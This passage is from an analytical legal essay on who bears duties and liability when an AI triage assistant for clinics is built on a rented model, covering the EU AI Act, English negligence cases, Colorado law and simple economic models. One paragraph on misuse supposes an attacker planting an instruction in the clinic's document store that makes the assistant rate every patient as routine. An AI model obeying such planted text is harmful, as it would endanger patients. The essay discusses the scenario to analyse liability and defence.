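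The list does not include error rates, test results or known failures, which are what the clinic firm most needs to know. A provider could complete every item without mentioning that its model tends to reassure patients with chest pain. The general duty to explain the model's limitations might cover such a weakness, but no item in the annex specifically requires the provider to disclose it.

Some integrators are not entitled even to this documentation. Article 53 exempts providers from the duty for models they release under a free and open-source licence, provided they publish the parameters, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. The exemption does not cover the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission also generally treats a model as general-purpose only if its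 training took more than 10²³ operations, so the supplier of a small specialised medical model may owe no Annex XII documentation.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine model providers only a year later. Its AI Office, which supervises them, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about recent safety incidents. Those questions concern incidents and the companies' safety practices, not the quality of the documentation that integrators receive.

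An integrator can raise that problem with the European Commission, whose *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets firms report a model provider that they believe has broken these rules. A complaint could lead to better documentation or a fine, but probably not before the firm's planned release date.

### What the provider of a high-risk system must do

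The software firm has the longest list of duties. Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs for the product's whole life. The firm must identify the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the product against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which makes an acceptance threshold compulsory.

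The Act doesn't set the threshold. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness against errors and protection against attacks. The firm must state its accuracy figures in the instructions for use, so before buying, a clinic could compare the assistant's rate of missed emergencies with its own nurses' rate. A firm that accepted missing 1% of emergencies would have to justify the figure to an authority. European standards bodies are preparing harmonised standards that should make such judgements more predictable.

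Other articles deal with how the firm organises its work:

- Article 17 requires a written quality management system, which covers testing procedures, supplier management and who is accountable for what. A small firm can use a simpler version.
- Articles 11 and 12 require technical documentation and automatic logs.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes warning them against trusting it too readily.
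- Article 72 requires the firm to collect and analyse information about performance after release.
- Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. For medical devices, reports of injuries go through device law instead.

Before release, the firm must also complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the product meets these requirements. The firm carries out this check itself if the triage system is high-risk only because of Annex III. If the system is also a class IIa medical device, the independent body that assesses the device also checks its compliance with the AI Act.

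A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a small firm the limit is the lower of the two, so a business with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000. That is not much more than the testing programme costs in a year, and such a firm may worry more about the authorities' power to take its product off the market.

### What the Act asks of the clinic

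Article 26 gives the clinic chain fewer duties, most of which concern how it uses the assistant. It must follow the firm's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the assistant, stop using it if it appears dangerous, and immediately tell the firm about serious incidents. It must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and tell patients when the assistant helps make decisions about them.

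The division works only if both the firm and the clinic carry out their duties. The firm can design a good alert for the nurse's screen, but the clinic decides whether a nurse is on duty to read it. If the instructions call for a response within five minutes and the clinic leaves the screen unattended at night, the clinic has broken Article 26 even if the assistant classified every message correctly.

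Public bodies and private companies that provide public services also have to assess the system's likely effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using it. This duty would apply to many clinics. Uuk reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

The Act originally required every provider and deployer to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", the knowledge needed to use AI systems sensibly. Since an amendment in 2026, they need only take measures to support the development of that literacy.

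### How the provider can change

Article 25 determines who counts as the provider when a product changes hands, content or purpose. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised the article, and the new text has been in force since 27 July 2026. As the European Commission's *Article 25* page sets out, a distributor, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of these circumstances:

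- **Rebranding:** it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- **Substantial modification:** it makes a major change to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- **New purpose:** it changes what a system is for, and the change makes an ordinary system high-risk.

The initial provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help its successor. Before the amendment, the Act described this help only in general terms. It now requires the initial provider to supply three things where relevant: technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. This list is much closer than Annex XII to what the clinic firm needs.

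The initial provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. It also owes the help only to a firm that takes over its existing system. A firm that builds a new product on a bare model has not done that, so it must rely on Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other assistance the suppliers will give. The amendment added AI models to the supplies that need such an agreement.

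Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source tools and components from its requirement for a written agreement, but it does not exempt general-purpose models. A company that publishes an open model may therefore need a written agreement with each integrator that builds a high-risk product, even though it may have no duty to write Annex XII documentation for integrators. Anyone can download such a model without contacting the company, so the company may never learn who those integrators are.

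### When a change is substantial

A change to a high-risk system is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. The new version needs a fresh assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys software for ranking job applicants. If the retailer adds video analysis and also uses the software to choose staff for promotion, it has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider. Schnurr finds smaller changes harder to classify, such as adjusting the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings or retraining on the latest year's applications.

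Replacing the underlying model is also a borderline case, and the clinic firm will face it whenever its supplier retires a version. Whether the change is substantial depends heavily on the firm's original assessment. If the assessment said that the firm would adopt new versions only after they passed the full emergency test, a switch that met this condition would probably not be substantial. If it covered only one dated version, the firm might have to repeat the assessment each time. The firm therefore has good reason to plan for model changes before the first release.

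The definition can also miss risks that arise when one system depends on another. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one product to score patients' risk before surgery and a second to monitor them afterwards. The second product sounds its alarm sooner for patients whom the first rated as high-risk. A planned update, which counts as routine, makes the first product more accurate for elderly patients. But it also changes what the scores mean, which makes the alarm less reliable. Patients may be in more danger even though nobody has made a substantial modification.

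### Fine-tuning and the one-third rule

The Act does not specify whether a firm that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of a new *model* and takes on the duties in Article 53, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes. Under the Commission's guidelines, the firm becomes the model's provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification, so it must document the changes and the new training data but not the whole model. The guidelines are not binding, and Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) describes the threshold as indicative.

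Hardly any integrator will reach it. The computing power needed to train a language model is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the words and parts of words in the training data. If a firm fine-tunes all of a model's parameters, their number is the same as in the original training and cancels out of the comparison. The firm would cross the line only if it used more than a third as many tokens as the model provider did. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means 5 trillion. The clinic assistant's 200,000 conversations a year, at 500 tokens each, come to 100 million. The firm would need 50,000 years of conversations.

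The rule spares small firms paperwork about a model they did not train, but it is based on computing power rather than danger. Even a little fine-tuning can make the assistant less safe. The Act addresses this through its duties on the finished system, so the firm has to test the fine-tuned assistant under Articles 9 and 15 however little computing power it used.

### The clinic assistant in four versions

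In each of the following versions, the assistant is high-risk because it triages emergency patients, a use listed in Annex III.

| Version | Provider of the high-risk system | Reason | Help the provider can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm builds the assistant on a rented model | The firm | It developed the system and sells it under its own name | Annex XII documentation and a written agreement with the supplier |
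| The firm also fine-tunes the model | The firm | The same, because fine-tuning on this scale does not create a new model provider | The same |
| The clinic chain puts its own name on the firm's finished assistant | The clinic chain | Rebranding | Documentation, known failure modes and test access from the firm |
| The clinic chain sets up a general assistant to sort patients' messages | The clinic chain | New purpose | The same from the assistant's provider, unless it ruled out high-risk use |

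In the first version, the help owed to the firm depends on whether it rents a general-purpose *system* or a bare model. Many commercial services wrap a model in filters, tools and an interface, which can make the product a system. Schnurr describes a company that builds a recruiting tool on such a system and becomes the provider because it has changed the system's purpose. A clinic firm in that position could ask for failure modes and test access under the amended article. If it rented the bare model, it would have to negotiate for them. An integrator should therefore find out which one it is renting, although the Act draws no sharp line between them.

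If a clinic chain's marketing department renamed the assistant after the chain, the chain would become responsible for risk management, technical documentation and incident reports. The chain might not expect this, since the software would be unchanged. The Act lets the parties agree to allocate the duties differently, so the chain should settle this with the firm before renaming the assistant.

The clinic chain is in the weakest position when it repurposes a general assistant. It knows less about the technology than a software firm, and the assistant's provider may owe it no help. The chain may avoid the medical device rules. Under the MDCG guidance, devices that a hospital or clinic makes for its own use are not high-risk on the device ground if they meet certain conditions. But that exemption does not remove the assistant from Annex III.

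The result could be different if the general assistant's provider had marketed it carelessly. Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an assistant presented as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. One sentence in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show doctors using the product. DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and warns that providers may struggle to rebut it. If the presumption held, the assistant's seller would be the provider of a high-risk system from the beginning, and the clinic chain would be only a deployer.

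Companies that sell general assistants have reason to exclude medical triage clearly and everywhere, because the exclusion keeps their product out of the high-risk category and frees them from having to help a customer who ignores it. A clinic that finds this exclusion would be wise to choose another product, since it would otherwise take on a provider's duties without the information needed to carry them out.

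The duties are less clear when staff use a general assistant informally. A nurse might paste in 20 messages and ask which patients to call first, even though nobody at the clinic chose the assistant for triage. Schnurr raises the same problem with HR staff who use a general assistant to summarise and compare job applications. He warns that a low threshold would turn a great many ordinary employers into providers of high-risk systems. A clinic can avoid the uncertainty by telling its nurses in writing which uses it allows.

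### Suppliers without a contract

Schnurr wrote his two papers in June 2026 for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank. They are part of a series that received support or comments from several CERRE members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. He identifies several real gaps in Article 25, but his solutions tend to limit what suppliers have to do.

A firm that buys a model through a cloud host may have no contract with the model provider. Article 25(4) refers only to agreements between the firm and its suppliers, and the host may know little about how the model fails. Schnurr proposes that information should follow the existing contracts, so the firm would ask the host and the host would ask the model provider. This is more practical than requiring the firm to find and contract with every company in the chain. But Article 25(4) specifies little about what the model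 provider owes the host, so the request could stop at the host. The firm would still be entitled to the Annex XII documentation, because Article 53 protects anyone who intends to build the model into a system.

Services that an agent calls while it is running are harder to handle. Suppose the assistant looks up drug interactions on a public website. The firm is unlikely to get a written agreement from the site's operator. Many such services are free, but that does not make them open-source, so the exemption for open-source tools does not clearly cover them. Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. The site's operator would then owe the firm nothing. That seems fair to the operator, but the firm must then test the information itself and decide what the assistant should do when the site is wrong or unavailable.

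A model supplier's right to refuse high-risk uses is also uncertain. The exception for providers that have ruled out such uses applies to the handover of a finished system, and Article 25(4) has no similar exception. Schnurr thinks suppliers should be able to opt out under Article 25(4) too, through clear terms of use, unless they market the model for high-risk work or knowingly accept a customer who does it. The proposal would stop a supplier from advertising to hospitals while disclaiming medical use in the small print. But if every leading model provider sincerely opted out, integrators of high-risk products would have few models to choose from.

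A supplier may accept the duty but still question its extent. In Schnurr's reading, the firm may request only what it needs to meet a specific obligation, and it can request more when the component has a greater influence on the system's risks. The clinic firm has a strong claim on this basis because the model writes the advice. It could reasonably ask for the model's test results on medical questions, but not for its source code.

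Trade secrets complicate such requests. Schnurr suggests that suppliers could publish general information, share test results under a confidentiality agreement, and show the most sensitive material only to a regulator or a trusted third party. The last option would suit a small firm that lacks the expertise to interpret the material. However, Article 25(4) does not currently let a supplier meet its duty by giving the information to a regulator instead of the firm.

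The rules on changed purposes also assume that somebody decided to change the purpose. An agent with access to a clinic's email and calendar might start ranking patients by urgency to help organise the day. Schnurr doubts that Article 25 can deal with a system whose real purpose emerges from its own behaviour. Until this is resolved, an integrator can reduce the risk by denying a general agent access to patients' messages.

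### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. The EU postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the recitals in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The amended Article 25 is already in force, but the duties it assigns will not apply until the high-risk rules do.

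| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Model providers' duties, including documentation for integrators |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for model providers; duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 August 2027 | Model providers' duties for models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as emergency triage and recruitment |
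| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products such as medical devices |

In December 2026, the clinic firm must make sure patients know they are writing to an AI system, but the AI Act does not yet require it to test for missed emergencies. If the assistant is high-risk on both grounds, the firm should prepare for the earlier date.

Under Article 111, the high-risk rules cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after a cut-off date, which was still 2 August 2026 in the Commission's draft guidelines. Existing systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A firm that builds on a rented model may not keep this exemption for long, because replacing a retired version of the model could amount to a significant change.

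Integrators also have to prepare without much of the guidance they were promised. The Commission text *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists separate guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. In May 2026 the Commission said it was still preparing the value-chain guidelines, and it had not published them by early December. The guidelines on which systems are high-risk were open for public consultation until 23 July 2026. Even when final, they will not bind the courts, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

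## Who owes a duty of care along the supply chain

The AI Act names a provider for each high-risk system and gives that provider most of the duties, but English negligence law does not assign duties this way. If the assistant tells a patient with a heart attack to wait, a judge must decide whether each company in the chain owed that patient a duty of care, and several may have. Few such cases have reached the courts, so the best guide is the non-binding legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the country's most senior judges, chairs the taskforce, and English courts have followed its earlier conclusions on cryptocurrency, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

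### Narrow applications and general models

A radiologist owes patients a duty of care whether she reads their scans with or without software. In the taskforce's example, the company that made the software would also owe them one if it knew, or should have known, that the software was likely to make errors, that radiologists would struggle to spot them, and that patients would suffer as a result. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the taskforce cites *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), in which Canada's Supreme Court held a maker of breast implants liable for failing to warn surgeons properly that the implants could rupture.

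The clinic firm fits this description closely. It built the assistant to sort patients by urgency, its own tests show that the assistant misses some emergencies, and no nurse sees the messages the assistant rates as routine. The firm would struggle to deny that it owed the patients a duty.

The model provider has a better argument that it owes no duty of care. A&O Shearman explains that the taskforce thinks a provider is unlikely to owe a duty for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model. The model can be built into so many products that a claimant may be unable to show that the provider should have foreseen a particular one. English courts are also reluctant to recognise a duty towards an unlimited class of people.

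But a provider may owe a duty where foreseeable use leads to foreseeable harm, and it could hardly call medical questions unforeseeable when OpenAI has its own consumer health tool. The patient's lawyers would ask whether the provider advertised its model for triage, helped the firm build the assistant, or had received reports that the model reassured people with chest pain. A provider that prohibited medical triage and enforced the prohibition would be in a much stronger position.

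### Updates and the duty of care

A developer may be more likely to have assumed a duty if it has already issued updates to deal with risks of harm. The taskforce bases this on *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), a case about the alleged theft of cryptocurrency. The Court of Appeal held it arguable that the developers of the cryptocurrency's software owed duties to its owners, because they controlled the code and fixed its bugs. The court did not decide whether the developers owed those duties, so the case gives limited support for a general rule.

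The rule could discourage companies from fixing their products. A&O Shearman replies that a company that leaves a known risk unfixed is more likely to injure someone, and more likely to be in breach if a court finds a duty anyway. That should be reason enough for the clinic firm to fix its product, since it almost certainly owes a duty already. The model provider has more reason to hesitate, because advertising an update as making medical advice safer would undermine its argument that it never had patients in mind.

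### Misuse and the "source of danger"

English law does not usually require people to prevent wrongdoing by strangers, but it makes an exception for someone who creates a source of danger that others then exploit. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), a company helped sell an old ship that was likely to end up in one of Bangladesh's dangerous breaking yards, where a worker died. The Court of Appeal held that the company arguably owed him a duty of care.

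The taskforce considers it "not impossible" that a developer could owe a duty on this basis if it released a system without suitable safeguards, knowing what harm misuse could do. It expects such cases to be rare, especially for general-purpose systems. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, which is not normally liable for stabbings. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of a powerful model could do far more damage than a knife.

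Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in the clinic's document store that makes the assistant rate every patient as routine. The model provider would probably not be liable, because the harm resulted from the attacker's crime. The firm still might be, because the taskforce accepts that a developer can be liable if it had the power to prevent misuse and should have used it. The firm controls which documents the assistant reads and who can edit them.

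Most wrong advice involves no attacker. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The taskforce compares such a system to a child, whose deliberate act does not usually excuse the careless adult who made it possible. The clinic firm therefore cannot avoid liability by arguing that the model made the decision, but the patient must still prove that the firm was careless.

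### Due diligence, testing and oversight

A judge would consider the firm's tests, its choice of model, and whether it should have used AI for this job at all. Nobody writes a model's rules line by line, so the taskforce expects attention to fall on the training data and on tests of the output. A claim may fail if a reasonable programmer could not have predicted how the system went wrong.

That defence weakens as knowledge spreads. Before researchers published their tests of ChatGPT Health in 2026, few programmers would have guessed that adding normal laboratory results could stop a suicide warning from appearing. An integrator that connects laboratory results to its assistant now has less excuse for not checking whether they stop such warnings.

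The taskforce's most detailed advice concerns professionals who use AI. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) lists failures that could be negligent, including poor due diligence, too little testing, ignorance of the system's limits and inadequate human oversight. The taskforce is particularly wary of new systems and untested suppliers. These points apply directly to the doctors who approve the assistant for the clinic, but only by analogy to the firm's engineers, since courts may not treat engineers as professionals entitled to be judged by their profession's customary practice.

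Oversight is the clinic's weakest point. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises clinicians to record why they used a tool, what they asked it, and why they agreed with its answer. At the clinic, no clinician approves the assistant's answers before patients read them. The clinic would have to persuade a judge that sampling conversations, checking what happened to patients, and having staff respond to alerts amounted to reasonable oversight of 200,000 conversations a year.

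Refusing to use AI can also be negligent. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who does not use an affordable system that is highly effective at finding tumours. If AI assistants began to catch emergencies that nurses regularly missed, a clinic that relied on nurses alone might one day have to justify that choice.

### How a careful hospital can be liable

Because software is not a legal person, nobody can be vicariously liable for its mistakes. A hospital may instead owe a non-delegable duty, which remains its responsibility even if it hires someone else to do the work. The taskforce's final statement includes the example of an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, which buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If the tool is faulty and a patient suffers, the trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care it has undertaken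 to provide. It may be liable even if it took every reasonable step.

The same reasoning would probably cover a private clinic chain that accepts people as patients. A patient could then sue the chain without showing that it had chosen or supervised the assistant badly.

The clinic's liability is less clear if nobody was careless. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the leading case on these duties, the Supreme Court held that a school could be liable for the negligence of outside contractors who ran its swimming lessons. The judges described a duty to ensure that whoever does the work takes care, which is less than a duty to guarantee safety. If the software firm had tested the assistant thoroughly and it still missed a heart attack, the clinic could argue that it was not liable because nobody had been negligent.

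A clinic that has to compensate a patient can seek a contribution under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but only from someone who is also liable to the patient. It could recover some or all of the money from a careless software firm. It could recover from the model provider only if the provider also owed the patient a duty, which is the most doubtful of the duties along the supply chain. A good contract would give the clinic a separate way to recover the money.

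### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. A page linked in the same answer ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages.

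Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, and saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

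The decision is weak authority on testing. It comes from a small-claims tribunal and binds no court in England or the United States. An employee represented the airline and gave no information about the nature of the chatbot, so Rivers had no reason to consider whether a supplier shared the blame. He also did not discuss what checks a careful airline would have made. He found a lack of care largely because the chatbot contradicted the airline's own web page.

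English law would probably reach a similar result for the clinic. The taskforce expects judges to treat a chatbot's statements as the business's own if the business presents the chatbot as communicating with its authority. It thinks a model provider or application developer is unlikely to count as the maker of those statements. A notice that AI wrote the answer and nobody checked it would also make the clinic less likely to count as the maker. But the notice would not excuse carelessness in choosing or supervising the assistant, and a patient with a physical injury can sue directly for that carelessness.

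### Causation when several parties contributed

The patient also has to prove causation. The taskforce thinks the usual test, whether the patient would have escaped harm but for the defendant's carelessness, will often work for AI because experts can run experiments. If the firm kept the patient's messages, the instructions and the model version, an expert could repeat the conversation 1,000 times without the missing safeguard and 1,000 times with it added. If the assistant told the patient to wait in 900 runs without the safeguard and in 50 with it, its absence probably caused the bad advice.

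If the firm kept no records, the court can make allowances for the claimant. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a seaman claimed for hearing loss, but his employer had failed to measure the noise on its ships. The Court of Appeal held that when an employer's breach has made the case hard to prove, judges should view the claimant's evidence generously and the employer's critically. The taskforce suggests the same approach for an application developer that should have recorded certain inputs and did not.

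An injured patient's claim is not necessarily harder to make when several parties were careless. Suppose the model provider released a careless update, the firm failed to retest the assistant, and the clinic never checked messages rated as routine. If each of them could have prevented the injury by taking care, each of them caused it. The patient can recover the full damages from any party that owed a duty of care, and the parties that owed one can divide the amount among themselves afterwards.

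Cases where delays add up are more difficult. The assistant's bad advice might delay a patient's care by four hours and an unattended alert screen by another two, with no way to tell which hours damaged the heart. An English court can then ask whether each party materially contributed to the damage. In *Williams v Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016), the Privy Council, which hears final appeals from several overseas territories, used this approach for a patient whose infection worsened during a hospital's negligent delay. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why the same approach could not apply to AI.

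The lawyers who have summarised the statement disagree about how far this principle goes. Suppose the assistant raised no alert and no nurse was at the screen to see one. The firm and the clinic could each argue that the patient would have waited even without its own failure. Mandagere describes the principle as covering damage that would not have happened without the wrongdoers' combined actions, which fits this case. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes it as covering contributions that were neither necessary nor sufficient on their own, which does not fit, because either failure was enough to delay treatment. American courts generally treat each sufficient cause as a cause, so the patient's claim would be less likely to fail on this point there.

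A rarer exception comes from *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), in which workers had developed a cancer caused by asbestos, and it was scientifically impossible to show which employer's asbestos was responsible. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. The taskforce thinks the opacity of AI might lead a court to make a similar exception.

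Courts may refuse to compensate patients for a lost chance of avoiding injury. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay in diagnosing cancer had cut a man's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords refused him compensation for the lost chance because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. A patient who had only a 25% chance of avoiding injury through better testing faces the same obstacle.

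### Colorado's abandoned duty of care

In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. This duty of care never took effect, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May 2026, about seven weeks before the original was due to start. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) confirms that the new law drops the duty for both groups.

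The replacement mainly requires companies to share information. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a developer must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known limitations and known harmful uses, and explain how to monitor it. It must also notify them of any update likely to materially change the system's output. The state's attorney general will enforce these duties. The legislature's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), states that the law creates no new right for individuals to sue. The law does set rules for dividing fault between developers and deployers when someone sues for discrimination under existing law.

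These duties start on 1 January 2027, the date Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave in late November in *A view from DC*. Companies may face little enforcement at first. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, says the attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" but complains that the promise is not binding.

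If the clinics were in Colorado, the state's new law would probably cover the assistant. The law applies to health care, and its exemption for "customer service triage" is limited to routine decisions that do not materially influence access to services. The software firm would then have to tell the clinic about the emergencies its assistant tends to miss. The model provider would owe information only if it had designed, marketed or contracted its model for such decisions. It would owe nothing if the firm had built the model into the assistant without the provider's actual knowledge, which gives providers some reason not to ask what their customers are building.

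Even the abandoned duty covered only discrimination. It would have helped a patient whom the assistant told to ignore chest pain only if, for instance, the assistant missed more heart attacks in women than in men.

### Why both companies should take care

English law places most of the risk on integrators and deployers, and Colorado has scaled its rules back to disclosure requirements. To see what this arrangement can cost, suppose an injury would cause a loss of 100, and that taking care would cost 2 for the model provider and 3 for the integrator.

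| Who takes care | Chance of harm | Expected loss | Cost of care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Provider only | 6% | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Integrator only | 5% | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Both | 1% | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The total cost is lowest when both the provider and the integrator take care. If the integrator is careful, the provider can spend 2 to reduce the expected loss by a further 4. If the provider is careful, the integrator can spend 3 to reduce it by a further 5.

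If the integrator has to pay for all harm, the provider gains nothing from taking care, so it takes none. The integrator still takes care, because that reduces its costs from 10 to 8. The total cost is then 8 instead of 6, and the injury rate is 5% instead of 1%. Making the provider pay for everything fails in the same way, with the roles reversed.

Splitting the loss does not help either. Spending 2 to prevent 4 is worthwhile for the provider only if it bears at least 50% of the loss, and spending 3 to prevent 5 is worthwhile for the integrator only if it bears at least 60%. Those shares add up to 110%, so no split can satisfy both conditions. If the provider bears 45% and the integrator 55%, neither takes care and the total rises to 10.

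Negligence can solve the problem because a careful company owes no damages. If only the provider is careless, it faces the whole expected loss of 5, which it can avoid by spending 2. If only the integrator is careless, it faces an expected loss of 6, which it can avoid by spending 3. Both therefore take care. A careless provider raises the risk from 1% to 5%, so its carelessness is responsible for four in five injuries, and causation is not an obstacle in this example.

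This works only if the provider owes a duty of care. Otherwise, the provider takes no care, the careful integrator owes nothing, and patients bear an expected loss of 5 unless the clinic has to pay.

The companies can sometimes fix this by contract. If the integrator is responsible for all harm, the provider's care is worth 4 to it, so it could pay the provider 3 to spend 2 on care, and both would gain. This works only if the provider is willing to negotiate and the integrator can check that the provider kept its promise. A small firm that accepts standard terms online, or rents the model through a cloud host, often can't negotiate with the provider or check what it did.

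### What happens if the law regulates only the integrator

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied minimum safety standards instead of damages. In their model, a provider builds a model to safety level *p*, and an integrator raises the finished product to level *s*. Safer products earn more, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. With their simplest numbers and revenue split equally, the profits are:

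provider: *s*/2 − *p*²

integrator: *s*/2 − (*s* − *p*)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, which reaches 0.5. If a regulator then requires the integrator, but not the provider, to ensure a level of at least 0.49, the provider can stop spending on safety and leave the integrator to reach 0.49 alone. The integrator still makes a tiny profit, so it stays in business, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

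| | Provider adds | Integrator adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Integrator must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and integrator 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, by up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard will backfire this way however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire.

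Standards for both companies can make the product safer and both companies richer. The companies could not achieve this with a promise alone, because once the provider had invested 0.5, the integrator would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the 0.5 it had promised. Regulation makes the promise believable, which may be one reason some companies ask for it.

The result depends on strong assumptions: customers pay more for safer products, the regulator enforces its standard perfectly, and there is only one provider and one integrator. A weak rule for clinics in one country is unlikely to make a provider with thousands of customers neglect safety. Still, the result is a reasonable warning about the AI Act, which makes the integrator responsible for the accuracy of a high-risk product but requires mainly documentation from most model providers. If authorities accepted a triage standard below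 what good firms already achieve, providers would have less reason to improve their models' medical advice.

### Should the integrator bear most of the risk?

The best argument for leaving most of the risk with the integrator is that the integrator decides what the product is for. The clinic firm chose to let a model advise patients, and it can test, narrow or abandon that use. The provider cannot examine the instructions, documents and alerts in every customer's product. In the two-party model, the provider's care prevents only 4 of loss, so it would be wasteful if it cost 5 instead of 2. Checking each customer's product could easily be that expensive. Providers liable for every use might also refuse medical customers.

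The argument is much weaker for faults in the model itself. Suppose 500 products share a dangerous tendency to reassure patients. The provider could correct it for $1 million, but if each integrator spent $20,000 working around it, the total would be $10 million. The provider may also be the only company that knows about the fault. The Future of Life Institute (2023), a group that campaigns on AI risk, argued that providers should bear more liability than operators where the providers know more about how a system was tested and what data went into it.

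A&O Shearman describes application developers as a "squeezed middle", because customers may hold developers responsible for losses that the developers cannot recover from the model provider. A firm with $2 million and no insurance cannot pay for many serious injuries, so the clinic or the patient bears the cost. The Medical Protection Society calls it inequitable that claims may by default be made against the NHS and private clinicians, and argues that shared liability would encourage developers to put safety first. The society protects doctors against the cost of claims, so it has an interest in moving that cost elsewhere, but the two-party model supports its point about incentives.

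The integrator should therefore carry the main duty for the product, and the provider a narrower one for matters that only it can know or easily fix. For the clinic assistant, the provider would have to disclose known failures in medical advice, give notice before changing the model, and correct dangerous faults in uses it promotes or knows to be common. English judges could impose these duties without new legislation by treating such uses as foreseeable. A patient would still have to find out what the provider knew, and most of that evidence is in the provider's files.

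## Product liability for integrators and model providers

Under strict product liability, the patient can avoid much of that search, because the claim does not depend on what anybody knew or how careful they were. An integrator that tested its product properly and released it on good evidence may therefore still have to pay damages.

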